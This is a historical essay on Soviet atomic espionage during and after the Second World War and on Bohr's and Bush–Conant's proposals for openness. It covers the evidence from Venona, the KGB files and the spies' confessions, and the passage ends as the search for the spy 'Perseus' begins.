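# Soviet atomic espionage and the claim that openness could have prevented the nuclear arms race

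## What did the advocates of openness think it could achieve?

During the Second World War the United States and Britain built the atomic bomb together in secret. The American programme, the Manhattan Project, took in the scientists of an earlier British programme code-named Tube Alloys. The Soviet Union was their ally from June 1941, but neither government told it about the bomb until 24 July 1945, when President Harry Truman mentioned to Joseph Stalin at the Potsdam conference that his country had a new weapon of unusual force. Stalin already knew about the bomb, because Soviet intelligence had been collecting British and then American work on it since 1941.

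In 1944, a few people who knew about the atomic bomb project, most famously the Danish physicist Niels Bohr, tried to persuade President Franklin Roosevelt and the British prime minister, Winston Churchill, that an early approach to Moscow or an end to scientific secrecy might prevent a nuclear arms race after the war. Roosevelt and Churchill refused, an arms race followed, and people have wondered ever since whether they missed a chance to prevent it. Soviet spying complicates the question, because it is not obvious what a government gains by sharing a secret that the other side has already stolen. Much depends on what the advocates proposed, and their proposals differed.

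### What was secret

Physicists in many countries knew before the war that a neutron can split a uranium nucleus and release a great deal of energy. If the splitting also releases enough new neutrons, the reaction spreads from nucleus to nucleus. Two materials can carry this reaction fast enough for a bomb. Uranium-235 makes up less than one per cent of natural uranium and is very hard to separate from the rest. Plutonium hardly exists in nature and has to be made from uranium in a reactor. Vannevar Bush, the engineer who ran American wartime research, told the government in *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs* (1942) that a bomb would need 15 to 25 kilograms of such material. He estimated that the whole programme would cost about $400 million and that production might begin around the end of 1944.

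The designers also had to bring the material together quickly enough. A gun-type bomb fires one piece of uranium into another. Implosion, which squeezes a plutonium core with explosives, caused far more trouble. In April 1945, General Leslie Groves, the project's military head, reported in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* that he expected the first gun-type bomb by about 1 August, without a full-scale test. He also reported that scientific difficulties had ended his hopes of having an implosion bomb that spring.

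Bohr (1944), in *Bohr Letter to Churchill*, reminded the prime minister that the principles behind the bomb were "common knowledge to physicists all over the world". So the secret was the engineering and the fact that somebody was working on a bomb on this scale.

Officials saw early that the bomb would still be a problem after the war. In his 1942 report, Bush warned that atomic power, with an explosive as its by-product, raised questions about post-war international relations "of the greatest gravity". Little came of the warning. According to the US Department of Energy's *First Steps Toward International Control*, the United States and Britain promised each other in the Quebec Agreement of August 1943 that neither would tell a third party about the bomb without the other's consent. Roosevelt therefore could not properly have told Stalin anything about it unless Churchill agreed.

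"Openness" here can mean disclosure, technical sharing or inspection. Disclosure means telling a rival that a project exists and roughly how far it has come. Technical sharing means handing over the scientific or engineering knowledge itself. Inspection means letting outsiders see one's sites and check one's claims, normally in exchange for the same right over theirs. If the rival already has sources inside the project, it learns little from disclosure, and technical sharing offers as a concession knowledge it may already be getting. Spies gave Moscow a view of American plants, but inspection would also have given Washington a view of Soviet ones, which the Americans would have wanted.

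### Bohr's proposal

Bohr ran the physics institute in Copenhagen and stayed there under German occupation until September 1943, when he escaped to Sweden in a small boat. The British flew him to England and told him about the bomb project, and by the end of the year he was in the United States as a member of the British team. Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, recalled in a 1964 talk about Bohr that his first serious question on arriving there was whether the bomb was really big enough (published in Meade, 2023, *J. Robert Oppenheimer*).

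Bohr was confident that, as things stood, the wartime alliance would not survive the peace, and he expected an unprecedented arms race to follow. He also expected bombs to become easier to make. He thought atomic energy could not be controlled without what he called an open world, where countries could see anything that might threaten their security. He knew the Soviet Union would find this very hard to accept, so he proposed consulting Moscow very early, as an ally that had suffered invasion and now shared a problem, and offering it full cooperation in the science and the industry.

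Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court justice who had heard of the project, took Bohr's ideas to Roosevelt early in 1944. Roosevelt offered some encouragement, which Bohr carried to London. There Sir John Anderson, the minister responsible for Tube Alloys, was sympathetic, but Churchill was not. Bohr and Churchill met on 16 May 1944, and by Oppenheimer's account Bohr hardly got a chance to speak. Six days later Bohr tried to repair the damage with a letter reminding Churchill how widely physicists knew the principles. He wrote cautiously, mentioning an "eventual competition" and the need for control, and observing that the project had taken a much smaller effort than anyone might have expected, but he never named the Soviet Union.

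Bohr made his full argument to Roosevelt in a memorandum of 3 July 1944. *Open Letter to the United Nations* (Bohr, 1950) reproduces long passages from it and from a second memorandum of 24 March 1945. His prose is difficult, but the reasoning is fairly clear on close reading.

Niels Bohr wrote that the Anglo-American lead was real but temporary, because researchers kept finding easier ways to make the materials. Without an agreement, he argued, the lead would give way to "a perpetual menace to human security". Customary controls would not be enough to stop states from secretly preparing to compete. States would have to open up their industry and military preparations, and none would do so without a guarantee of common security in return.

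Besides describing what a treaty would have to contain, Bohr argued that the allies could assure themselves of "the sincerity of the intentions of the others" only by taking up the question of what each would concede. He thought the side with the lead should start these talks soon, because waiting until the weapon was finished might forfeit the opportunity.

The memorandum of March 1945 gives more detail on each kind of openness. Disclosure could be very slight at first, with governments only asking one another what attitude each would take if the known possibilities of atomic physics were realised on a scale that called for exceptional action. A diplomat could ask this without admitting that any factory existed. Technical sharing would come later and go further, with universal access to full information about scientific discoveries. For inspection, Bohr wanted every major technical enterprise,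 industrial or military, open to international control, with a standing committee of experts to keep the rules up to date. He thought this would work well because making the materials takes such distinctive plants, but he attached a large condition, "provided only that the right of supervision is guaranteed". Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a study of the early control plans, note that the 1944 memorandum offered no specifics on stages, verification, raw materials or the disposal of existing weapons. The passages from 1945 supply only some of these details.

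Bohr wanted a small disclosure at once, without giving Moscow blueprints, and he treated sharing and inspection as terms of an agreement still to be made. His hopes for that agreement went well beyond the bomb. He wrote that free access to information would remove obstacles to nations' knowledge of one another's lives, and that an understanding on this subject might help to settle older quarrels. Oppenheimer put it more bluntly, saying that Bohr thought the offer might change the whole character of Soviet policy.

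### The refusal at Hyde Park

Roosevelt received Bohr on 26 August 1944, and Bohr left greatly encouraged. Less than a month later, Roosevelt and Churchill met at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, New York, and initialled an aide-mémoire (Roosevelt and Churchill, 1944, *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal*). They rejected the suggestion that "the world should be informed" with a view to an international agreement. They agreed to keep the matter in the utmost secrecy, that the bomb, once ready, might perhaps be used against Japan, and that Anglo-American collaboration would continue after the war. The last clause called for enquiries into Bohr's activities and steps to ensure that he leaked nothing, "particularly to the Russians".

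Oppenheimer thought the note rested on a substantial misunderstanding. Bohr wanted someone with Roosevelt's authority to speak privately to Stalin, or to someone with Stalin's authority, rather than to inform the world. He thought the public should hear only after the governments had agreed. There was certainly confusion about his ideas. Three days after Hyde Park, Roosevelt questioned Bush about Bohr in front of Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser. In *Bush's Memo of Conference*, Bush (1944) recorded that Bohr's ideas seemed to involve threatening Germany with the bomb and then keeping the peace through joint British and American control, which is close to the opposite of what Bohr had written.

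Still, a clearer explanation would probably not have won Churchill over. He had already told Bush that Germany or Russia might win the race for a weapon of international blackmail unless Americans and Britons worked together, and the Department of Energy's historians say he wanted a joint monopoly to secure the peace. Telling Stalin privately would have conflicted with that policy as much as a public announcement. Roosevelt's response is harder to judge, since he had encouraged Bohr in August and signed a statement opposing him in September.

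The suspicion of Bohr did not last. *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (Bush, 1944) reports that Bush and Groves discussed Bohr on 23 September and saw little danger that he would be indiscreet about the more secret parts of the project. Soviet intelligence did send men to question Bohr about the bomb, but only after the war, as recorded in a November 1945 letter to Stalin in the Wilson Center's digital archive.

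Roosevelt showed the note to none of his advisers. After his death in April 1945, American officials had no authenticated text, so Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, had to ask the British for a photocopy. The State Department's printed version, *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*, leaves out the clause about Bohr.

### What Bush and Conant wanted

Bush had been moving towards a similar position by a different route, together with James Conant, the chemist and president of Harvard who worked beside him on the project. Bush disliked what he heard from Roosevelt on 22 September. Bush (1944), *Memorandum to Dr. Conant*, records that three days later he told Stimson that the President seemed to think America and Britain could keep the bomb to themselves and so control the peace of the world. Bush feared that this would drive Russia to extraordinary secret efforts of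 its own and lead to a clash perhaps twenty years later. He thought complete scientific interchange among all countries would make a secret race much less dangerous.

Stimson asked for something on paper, and Bush and Conant gave him a memorandum dated 30 September 1944. It put the Soviet Union only three or four years from a bomb. Most of the case hangs on that number. If the lead was so short, the Americans would be trading away something that was going to expire anyway. Groves thought that the Soviets would need twenty years, and for anyone who believed him the monopoly was worth keeping. (The first Soviet test came in August 1949.)

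The memorandum called the free interchange of scientific information "a great step forward in removing some of the dangers to civilization" (quoted in Turchetti 2020, *The (Science Diplomacy) Origins of the Cold War*). Turchetti describes the plan as sharing information on the atom bomb, which is a little too broad, since Zaidi and Dafoe report that manufacturing and military details were to stay secret. The plan would also have given an international organisation unimpeded access to laboratories, industrial plants and military facilities everywhere.

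Bush and Conant disagreed with Bohr about disclosure. Bohr's plan centered on telling Stalin privately before the bomb was used, and theirs did not include this. In a separate letter to Stimson on 19 September, they had argued for releasing a great deal of information to the public once the bomb had been used. Their reason, according to *Postwar Planning*, a chapter of the Energy Department's short history of the project, was that a free country could not keep the secret for long. Bush told Roosevelt much the same on 22 September.

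Advocates of openness thought scientific exchange could expose secret weapons programmes. Bush explained this best when writing about germ warfare, which he could discuss more freely than the bomb and privately called an "entering wedge" for it. In a letter to Conant of 24 October 1944, published by Wellerstein (2012) in *Biological Warfare*, he reasoned that if biologists from all countries met regularly and a central body collected public health data, there would be a fair chance of discovering a large secret weapons programme. He added that any country without aggressive intentions would be inclined to join in good faith. Wellerstein notes that Bohr made a similar argument, since a nation's physicists could hardly all disappear from view without their colleagues abroad concluding that they were working on a weapon.

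Wellerstein is not persuaded. "An invitation to a conference is not a verification mechanism," he writes, and states can run shadow programmes staffed by scientists who are happy to deceive their foreign friends. The Manhattan Project, which hid a large part of Anglo-American physics in the desert, supports his point. But his objection applies to exchange without inspection. The September memorandum and Bohr's 1945 memorandum both included inspectors, and the harder question for both was whether Stalin would have let them in. Roosevelt never had to consider that question, because neither Bush nor Stimson sent him the September memorandum.

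### How much Bohr thought Moscow knew

Bush warned Stimson that Russia might be driven to build a bomb if America and Britain shut it out. In fact, a Soviet project already existed, and spies were passing it information. Bohr's position was different, and the evidence for it starts with a letter from an old friend.

The Soviet physicist Pyotr Kapitsa had worked in Cambridge for a dozen years with Ernest Rutherford, Bohr's mentor. The reference entry *Kapitsa (or Kapitza), Petr Leonidovich* recounts that Moscow stopped him from returning there in 1934. When Kapitsa heard that Bohr had escaped to Sweden, he wrote to invite him to the Soviet Union. The letter took months to arrive. Kapitsa's son told the broadcaster WGBH that a Soviet diplomat in London gave it to Bohr, with the full knowledge of the British, about a week before the meeting with Churchill. In Oppenheimer's account, Bohr received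 it after returning to London in April. Either way, it reached him just as he was trying to persuade Churchill to bring the Russians in, which cannot have helped his case. Bohr sent a friendly and cautious reply and did not go.

By Oppenheimer's account, Bohr concluded from the letter that the Russians "were interested in the nuclear prospects". The letter would hardly support a stronger inference, since a physicist might invite a famous refugee colleague to Moscow for ordinary reasons. *Postwar Planning* goes much further and claims Bohr was aware that the Russians had known about the Manhattan Project since 1942. Bohr's own letters and memoranda do not support this.

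*On the fortieth anniversary of the victory of the Soviet people* (1985), published in a Soviet physics journal, prints a letter that Bohr wrote to Roosevelt on 7 September 1944. Bohr told the President that various countries had made preparations to release atomic energy, and that any information about American success that might have leaked, "however scanty", was likely to have intensified similar efforts elsewhere. He added that the victors would soon have equal access to German expertise. He suggested that scientists who had known one another before the war might help convey to other countries how much was at stake, with full regard to security. Oppenheimer suspected that this suggestion did harm. Bohr had been invited to Moscow, so it may well have sounded like an offer to leak.

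Bohr assumed that the Soviets knew the physics, were interested in its uses, and might have picked up scraps about the American work, but he seems to have thought they lacked the whole picture. Looking back in 1948, he described the purpose of the wartime initiative as "making all partners aware of the actual situation which would have to be faced", which would have had little point if Stalin already knew it. By then he was also arguing that the pioneering countries were well placed to propose full openness because they had valuable information to offer. That information would be a much weaker inducement if the Soviets had already stolen it.

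The rest of Bohr's case holds up better if Stalin already knew about the bomb. Britain and the United States could still have asked what he would concede and watched how he answered, even if the question did not surprise him. Bohr never spelled out that if Stalin knew about the bomb, he also knew his allies were hiding it from him. Bohr came nearest in July 1944, when he wrote that an initiative should "uproot any cause of distrust" between the powers.

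He did see that an offer could come too late. In March 1945 he warned that if the Americans waited until rival preparations had reached an advanced stage, their approach might have "the appearance of an attempt at coercion", which no great nation would accept. How close the Soviet Union was to that stage depended partly on what its spies had already delivered.

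## What did Fuchs, Hall and the other sources pass to Moscow, and how is it known?

Moscow learned in the autumn of 1941 that Britain was considering a uranium bomb. By the end of June 1945 it had a description of the plutonium bomb that the Americans were about to test. Historians know this from Soviet cables that American codebreakers decrypted, from Soviet files that came out after 1991, and from the confessions of some of the spies. This evidence has large gaps because most of the cables remain unreadable, most of the files remain closed, and arrested spies seldom tell everything. Unlike the best-established deliveries, some of the most famous accusations rest on only one kind of evidence.

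### The decrypted cables

The US Army had been collecting Soviet diplomatic telegrams since 1939 without studying them. On 1 February 1943 it assigned Gene Grabeel, a former schoolteacher, to study them at Arlington Hall in Virginia. Her small project, later code-named Venona, ran until 1980. *The Venona Story* (2019), Robert Benson's official history for the National Security Agency, explains that the telegrams used five cipher systems, one each for trade messages, ordinary diplomacy, the KGB (the state security service, which went by other names at the time), the GRU (military intelligence) and naval intelligence.

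A Soviet clerk first used a codebook to turn words and phrases into numbers. He then added random digits from a page of a "one-time pad", which only the sender and the receiver had. Analysis can't break such a message if the page is never reused, but the Soviet plant that made the pads duplicated some pages. When two coded messages, A and B, were encrypted with the same random digits, K, the analysts could subtract B + K from A + K to get A − B. This was still a mixture of two coded texts, and they had to rebuild the codebook number by number, but they now had patterns to work with.

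The Venona codebreaking project exposed the wartime spying only after the war. Richard Hallock, an archaeologist serving in the army, found a weakness in the encryption of Soviet trade messages in October 1943. Meredith Gardner, a language teacher, began to read KGB messages in 1946, about two years after they were sent. That December he broke one that listed leading scientists on the Manhattan Project.

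The decrypted telegrams also exposed only part of the espionage. The analysts could read 49 per cent of the KGB's 1944 messages from New York to Moscow, 15 per cent of those from 1943, and 1.8 per cent of those from 1942. They read very little GRU traffic, and only one of the 49 messages on atomic spying that the agency released in 1995 came from the GRU. This limits the evidence on Fuchs, who worked for the GRU until he moved to America. The telegrams were short, and stolen documents travelled by courier, so a telegram usually records only that a report had arrived and roughly what it covered.

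The FBI could match most, but not all, of the cover names to people by searching its files and investigating suspects. The KGB sometimes gave the same name to different people. A footnote in one translation identified "Bumble-Bee" as David Greenglass, a machinist at Los Alamos in New Mexico. Somebody later corrected it by hand to Walter Lippmann, the newspaper columnist.

### The Soviet records

Igor Kurchatov, the physicist who directed the Soviet bomb project from 1943, wrote memoranda that assessed the stolen papers he received and listed what else he wanted. These are especially useful because they record what a Soviet scientist had seen. The KGB gave copies of some of them, as part of a set of about 300 pages, to a Moscow institute for the history of science, which prepared most of the set for its journal in 1992.

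According to a note by the historian David Holloway on his sources, in the bulletin of the Cold War International History Project (1994), the Russian Ministry of Atomic Power had the issue withdrawn that autumn, saying that two of the documents might violate the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. One of them described the design of the bomb that the Americans tested on 16 July 1945, based on information that Fuchs had supplied. Copies reached researchers anyway, and a former Soviet intelligence officer, Pavel Sudoplatov, reprinted some of the documents in his memoirs.

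The same ministry later published a series of documents, *Atomnyi proekt SSSR* ("The Atomic Project of the USSR"). *Was Oppenheimer a Soviet Spy?*, a debate among writers on intelligence by Schecter, Schecter and colleagues, cites a volume from 2000. In that debate, Jerrold and Leona Schecter complained that the ministry had released earlier and later papers but not the critical ones from 1944 and 1945. Official selections like this are good evidence for what they contain, but readers can learn little from them about what was left out.

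Alexander Vassiliev's notebooks are the fullest source on the KGB's side. Vassiliev was a former KGB officer turned journalist, and from 1994 to 1996 the Russian foreign intelligence service let him read its files for a book project. He was not allowed to photocopy them, so he took notes by hand, filling 1,115 pages. He left Russia in 1996 without the notebooks, and friends sent them to him in London by courier in 2001. Haynes and Klehr, American historians who later worked with him, tell this story in *Alexander Vassiliev's Notebooks* (2009) and judge the notes genuine. They found Venona telegrams in the notes with the undeciphered passages filled in, and people whose lives fitted cover names that the FBI had never identified.

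Haynes and Klehr wrote a book with Vassiliev, so they had a stake in whether his notes are reliable, and the originals are still closed, so nobody can check the notes against them. But at least one later event supports the notes. A 1999 book drawing on Vassiliev's research placed a British source called "Tina" at a metals research association. In September of that year Melita Norwood, a retired secretary, confessed that she had spied for the Soviet Union while working there. Dombey (2010), in *A review of Atomic the First War of Physics*, recalls that he could then identify her as Tina.

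Vassiliev's notes on the bomb come mainly from the first volume of the KGB's file on the project, code-named "Enormous". That volume runs to the end of 1945. The notes contain little on the GRU's agents. Vassiliev added some of the real names beside the cover names himself, in the margins, so readers cannot always tell whether a name was in the original document.

### The British papers of 1941

In the summer of 1941 the Maud Committee, a group of British scientists, reported that a uranium bomb was feasible. Moscow heard about the Anglo-American discussions that September, according to the US Department of Energy's overview *Espionage and the Manhattan Project*. The source was probably John Cairncross, private secretary to Lord Hankey, a minister who knew of the British discussions. Donald Maclean, a diplomat who had also been a Soviet agent since his Cambridge days, sent word at about the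 same time.

Historians have disagreed about which man was the source of the surviving messages on the British cabinet's discussions. Sudoplatov's memoirs named Maclean. Thomas Powers, an American writer on intelligence, named Cairncross in a review of the memoirs in The New York Review of Books in June 1994. In 1993 Cairncross had denied being the source.

The KGB's account favours Cairncross. In August 1945 its officers reported that the first materials on Enormous had come from a source called "Liszt" at the end of 1941, including top secret papers on the problem and on what the British government was doing about it. Vassiliev copied this report into *Yellow Notebook No.1* (2007) and wrote Cairncross's name beside the cover name. The dates still differ, September against the end of the year, but perhaps only because a telegram went first and the papers followed. Maclean could still have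 sent a separate warning.

Whoever sent the papers, they dealt with feasibility and policy, because nobody had built a bomb by 1941. Liszt was also a limited source. In December 1941 the London station asked him why two American scientists had come to Britain, and he could not find out.

The information from the United States was much worse. In March 1942 Clarence Hiskey, a chemist at Columbia University, told a friend that he was working on a radioactive bomb that could destroy New York. He also said, wrongly, that the Germans were far ahead. The friend, a KGB courier, said he hoped the Soviets knew about it, and Hiskey said he hoped so too. Moscow judged the report accurate in substance but exaggerated, and sent back seven questions, including how the Americans were separating uranium-235 and how far the work on a bomb had come. The KGB tried for the next three years to recruit Hiskey but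 failed.

### American secrets by way of Britain

For much of the war, the KGB learned more about the American project in London than in New York, because the Americans sent technical reports to their British partners. Its best source there was "Eric", whom Vassiliev identified as Engelbert (Bertel) Broda, an Austrian chemist at a Cambridge laboratory that received these reports.

Broda volunteered a survey of the British and American work at the end of 1942, and a KGB officer met him in an underground station on 24 January 1943. By August 1943 his handlers considered him their main source on both. In March 1944 he gave them an American design for an experimental reactor, which he thought complete enough to build from. In August 1944 a colleague who was going to Canada lent him the key to the library where the laboratory kept its secret reports. The KGB copied the key and soon had all the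 American reports in the latest batch. Broda refused even small sums beyond his expenses.

Norwood passed a narrower range of material. Her office dealt with the project's metallurgy, and in June 1945 the London station reported that it had everything on the subject from her office, more than 35 reports along with letters between specialists.

According to a KGB plan from November 1944, most of the agency's information on the American project came from its London station. New York had recruited only one agent for the work since the beginning, and he did not know he was working for the Soviets. The officials who wrote this were blaming their colleagues, so they may have exaggerated. Still, their account is hard to reconcile with the idea that Moscow had high-level informants throughout the American project from the start.

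### Klaus Fuchs

Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist and Communist who had fled to Britain from the Nazis, joined Rudolf Peierls at the University of Birmingham in May 1941. Peierls, also a refugee, was calculating how much uranium-235 a bomb would need. According to a KGB telegram of January 1944, the GRU had recruited Fuchs in August 1941, while OSTI dates his offer to spy to late 1941. Either way, he was passing on British research from an early stage. Ruth Werner, an experienced Soviet agent, met him five or six times before he left for America.

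Less evidence is available for this period because the GRU's files are closed. Fuchs probably gave the GRU mostly his own work and Peierls's, on the theory of the bomb and on separating uranium-235. Powers notes that Kurchatov had seen only British secret papers when he wrote his first memoranda on the intelligence in March 1943. He did not know that Enrico Fermi had started the first reactor in Chicago three months earlier, and he was not sure that the Americans had a bomb programme at all.

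Fuchs reached New York at the end of 1943 with a party of British scientists, and the KGB took over handling him. He worked on gaseous diffusion, which enriches uranium by pumping it as a gas through very fine barriers. *The February 9, 1944 cable*, the American television programme NOVA's commentary on a decrypted telegram, describes his first reported meeting with his courier, the Philadelphia chemist Harry Gold. According to the KGB notes, Fuchs handed over papers on his own work in February, another 50 pages in March and a third instalment of one report in June. Moscow complained that a typist in New York seemed to have a very poor understanding of English. Fuchs complained that the Americans were keeping information from him despite the agreement with Britain.

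The KGB then lost contact with Fuchs, who moved to Los Alamos in August 1944. Its New York station thought he might have gone back to England until Gold visited Fuchs's sister in Massachusetts that November. Fuchs met Gold again at her house on 21 February 1945 and gave him notes from his work on implosion. These notes changed what Moscow knew about the bomb itself. On 7 April Kurchatov wrote that the Soviets had found out about implosion "only recently". Three days later Moscow told the New York station that the information from Fuchs was of great value and included the station's first account of another way to separate uranium, the electromagnetic method.

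In June 1945 Fuchs met Gold in Santa Fe. Gold reported that Fuchs gave him a large bundle that included the design of something Gold called "I.", evidently the implosion bomb. Fuchs told him that the test would take place around 10 July and that if it went well the Americans would soon use a bomb in the Pacific war. The document withdrawn from the Russian journal confirms that Moscow received a detailed description of the weapon, which Soviet scientists used for their first bomb. Fuchs delivered more papers on 19 September.

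Fuchs returned to Britain in June 1946 and joined the atomic research station at Harwell, where he resumed contact with Soviet intelligence and passed information intermittently until 1949. The evidence for this period is his confession and the recollections of Alexander Feklisov, the KGB officer who ran him after the war. The cables and Vassiliev's volume on Enormous do not extend that far.

### How "Rest" became Klaus Fuchs

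British and American investigators identified Fuchs from the Venona cables in the summer of 1949, and Dombey sets out their reasoning. The cables referred to a source code-named "Rest", who became "Charles" in October 1944. He knew about uranium separation, the quantity needed for a bomb, and implosion, and very few people knew about all three. Peierls was an obvious suspect because he was the senior British theorist at Los Alamos, had written about or worked on all three subjects, and had a Russian wife.

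A Soviet cable of 15 June 1944 recorded that a source code-named Rest had delivered a report numbered MSN-12. The British scientists in New York used that series for their papers on gaseous diffusion, and Fuchs had written MSN-12. This was strong evidence that Rest was Fuchs, though a colleague such as Peierls could have passed on his paper.

Another cable, of 16 November 1944, reported that Charles had not left for "the Island" (Britain) but was at "Camp 2" (Los Alamos), and that he had flown to Chicago and telephoned his sister. Fuchs had visited the Chicago laboratory on official business late that year, while Peierls had stayed in New Mexico. This ruled out Peierls and left little doubt that Charles was Fuchs.

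The investigators still could not take Fuchs to court, because the cables were inadmissible and using them would have revealed to Moscow that its cipher had been broken. So William Skardon of the British Security Service questioned him, and Fuchs confessed in January 1950 and received a 14-year sentence. His confession made the case public, and for decades it was almost the only evidence outsiders could see.

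Vassiliev found both telegrams in the KGB file, and his notes include the report that Rest delivered in June and the telephone call from Chicago. Because these are the KGB's copies of the same messages, they confirm that the codebreakers read them correctly but do not independently corroborate what the messages say. The independent corroboration came from Fuchs himself.

### Theodore Hall

Theodore Hall was a 19-year-old physicist at Los Alamos when he went to the Soviets during a visit to New York in October 1944. The start of his spying is usually dated to November, but that is when the Soviet station telegraphed the news to Moscow.

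Hall did not know how to find a Soviet intelligence officer. He tried the office of a Soviet film distributor, whose director sent him to Sergei Kurnakov, a journalist with a Russian-language newspaper who also worked for the KGB under the name "Beck". Kurnakov talked to him for about an hour about Communism and education, while Hall bit his nails, and then asked what was really worrying him. Hall explained the principle of the bomb and handed over a written report on the laboratory with a list of the physicists. His friend Saville Sax thought things were moving too slowly and took a copy to the Soviet consulate as well.

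Kurnakov asked Hall why he was giving away American secrets. Hall said that the Soviet Union was the only country that could be trusted with such a terrible thing, but since nobody could take it away from the others, Moscow ought to know that the bomb existed and follow its progress. Otherwise, he said, it might face blackmail at a peace conference. Hall's reasoning partly resembled Bohr's, but Hall told Moscow on his own, and Washington could ask for nothing in return because it did not know.

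His next known delivery came in the spring of 1945. Sax travelled to New Mexico by bus, copied Hall's notes onto a newspaper in milk, which works as invisible ink, burned the originals, and was back in New York by 11 May. The officer who developed the newspaper could not read some of the words but thought the material very valuable. A cable of 26 May, which Venona partly decrypted, included Hall's list of the project's sites. OSTI's historians describe his information on implosion as less detailed than Fuchs's and useful mainly as a supplement and a check. He and Fuchs did not know about each other, so Moscow could compare two independent reports from the same laboratory. A third meeting, planned for July, was delayed until 18 August, after the bombing of Japan.

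The identification of Hall is unusually secure because a cable of 12 November 1944 gave his real name, age and university. He admitted nothing when the FBI questioned him in the early 1950s, and the American government would not expose Venona to prosecute him. His name became public when the cables were released in the mid-1990s.

Hall's roommate at Los Alamos, a young physicist, also disliked the secrecy. Early in 1945 he said that he would tell Soviet representatives about the bomb if he had the chance. When Hall hinted that he had already done something similar, his roommate became frightened and moved out two weeks later. Hall told Sax about this, and Moscow was furious when it found out.

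### Greenglass, Koval, Seborer and others

David Greenglass was an army machinist who worked on parts for implosion experiments at Los Alamos. His wife Ruth visited him late in 1944 and, before the year ended, told the KGB's New York station that he was willing to help. She also passed on his remark that the camp's leaders were openly taking measures to keep information from the Russians, and that some of the staff resented it.

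Moscow asked Greenglass about the layout of the camp, the people and the work. Gold collected material from him in June 1945, and he gave more to his brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg, that September. His drawings of the bomb were crude. The cables, the KGB notes and his 1950 confession establish that he spied. Even careful summaries can get cover names wrong. OSTI identifies "Wasp" as his sister, Ethel Rosenberg, but in Vassiliev's notes Wasp has just come back from visiting her husband in New Mexico, so she must be Greenglass's wife, Ruth.

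George Koval was an American who moved to the Soviet Union as a young man and returned as a GRU agent. The US Army drafted him and sent him to Oak Ridge, the uranium plant in Tennessee, and later to Dayton, Ohio, where the project made polonium for the bomb's trigger. His case became widely known in 2007, when President Vladimir Putin honoured him posthumously. Good evidence shows that he worked on the project, but what we know about what he reported and when comes mostly from Russian accounts, which nobody can check against the GRU's files.

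Oscar Seborer, an army technician at Los Alamos from 1944, was not publicly known as a spy until 2019, when historians used FBI files to identify him as "Godsend", a cover name in Vassiliev's notebooks. He left for the Soviet bloc in the early 1950s. He is the fourth known spy at the laboratory, but no known document describes what he handed over.

The remaining sources supplied partial information. Alan Nunn May, a British physicist working in Canada, passed on what he knew about reactors in February 1945. He also gave the GRU about a milligram of slightly enriched uranium oxide and a tenth of a milligram of another uranium isotope. British official historians found that he had no contact with weapon design. A Soviet cipher clerk's defection exposed him after the war. The evidence against Bruno Pontecorvo, another physicist in Canada, is weaker. He defected to the Soviet Union in 1950, and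 security officials concluded that he had probably spied during the war, but he always denied it.

In the summer of 1944 an unidentified visitor walked into the Soviet consulate in New York, left a package of secret papers on the project and walked out. Moscow found the material extremely interesting and was appalled that the station had given it only a few lines in a list. It demanded that the officers find the visitor, but they never did.

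### The charges against Oppenheimer, Fermi, Szilard and Bohr

In 1994 Sudoplatov published *Special Tasks*, a memoir written with his son and the Schecters. It alleged that J. Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard had deliberately given atomic secrets to the Soviet Union, and that Niels Bohr had encouraged and later helped them. If this were true, the project's leading scientists would have been carrying out a policy of openness on their own, and the history of Bohr's proposal would need rewriting.

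The story is not credible. Powers observed that real espionage cases are full of detail about meetings, couriers and documents, and the book offered almost none. Several of the details it did give were wrong. It described Szilard as one of the designers of Los Alamos, but he never worked there during the war. It said Oppenheimer told a Soviet official in December 1941 about a planned move to a new laboratory, nearly a year before anyone proposed one. It also said Pontecorvo reported the success of Fermi's reactor in a coded phrase about an Italian sailor. The phrase was a version of one that the physicist Arthur Compton had made up during a telephone call, and Pontecorvo was in Oklahoma at the time.

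Kurchatov's memoranda, some of which appear in an appendix to the same book, are even stronger evidence against the claim. In March 1943 he did not know about Fermi's reactor, which would be unlikely if Fermi had been passing secrets in 1942. Sudoplatov said on tape that these scientists "were not our agents". He also said that "Star" was Szilard and that he thought "Mlad" was Pontecorvo. Vassiliev's notes identify Star as Sax and Mlad as Hall, and the decrypted cables also identify Hall.

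The charge against Bohr concerns a visit in November 1945 by Yakov Terletsky, a physicist sent by Soviet intelligence. *Special Tasks* described Bohr pointing out the fault in a plan for a Soviet reactor. Terletsky's own account mentions no such plan. Bohr's son Aage, who was present, said his father referred Terletsky to the Smyth Report, the official history of the bomb that the US government had published in August. Bohr had also told the British and Americans about the approach. Holloway compared the secret police's record of Bohr's answers with the Smyth Report and found Bohr had not gone beyond it.

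The evidence about Oppenheimer is more disputed. He had close ties to Communists, and KGB officers believed that he was a secret party member. The Schecters later produced a letter of 2 October 1944 in which Vsevolod Merkulov, the head of state security, told his superior Lavrenty Beria that Oppenheimer had helped several Soviet sources gain access to research. In the debate with the Schecters, Hayden Peake, a former US Army intelligence officer, accepted the letter and its implications. The historian Gregg Herken disagreed and judged the case "not proven". He traced the claim to Grigory Kheifets, the KGB's man in San Francisco, who was in trouble with Moscow and had every reason to boast.

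Vassiliev's notes support Herken, and perhaps go further. In January 1943 Moscow wrote that the GRU had been working on Oppenheimer since June 1942 and that recruiting him did not seem possible. In February 1944 KGB officers were asking whether the GRU had recruited him and planning their own approach. That December, two months after Merkulov's letter, Moscow told New York it knew only that Oppenheimer was in charge at Los Alamos. He was still on a list of targets in the autumn of 1945. Fermi was also a target. The KGB hoped to make contact with him at a scientific congress in Moscow in June 1945 and find out what he thought of the Soviet Union, which it would not have needed to do with one of its own sources. The notes do not exclude the possibility that Oppenheimer did an informal favour for Communist friends, but they contain no sign that he spied for the KGB.

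### The search for Perseus

In 1992 Anatoli Yatskov, who had handled atomic spies in New York, told *The Washington Post* that the Soviets had another physicist at Los Alamos, code-named Perseus. Perseus had supposedly been in contact with them since 1942, his courier was an American named Lona Cohen, and he was still alive. Journalists and historians searched for him among elderly physicists.

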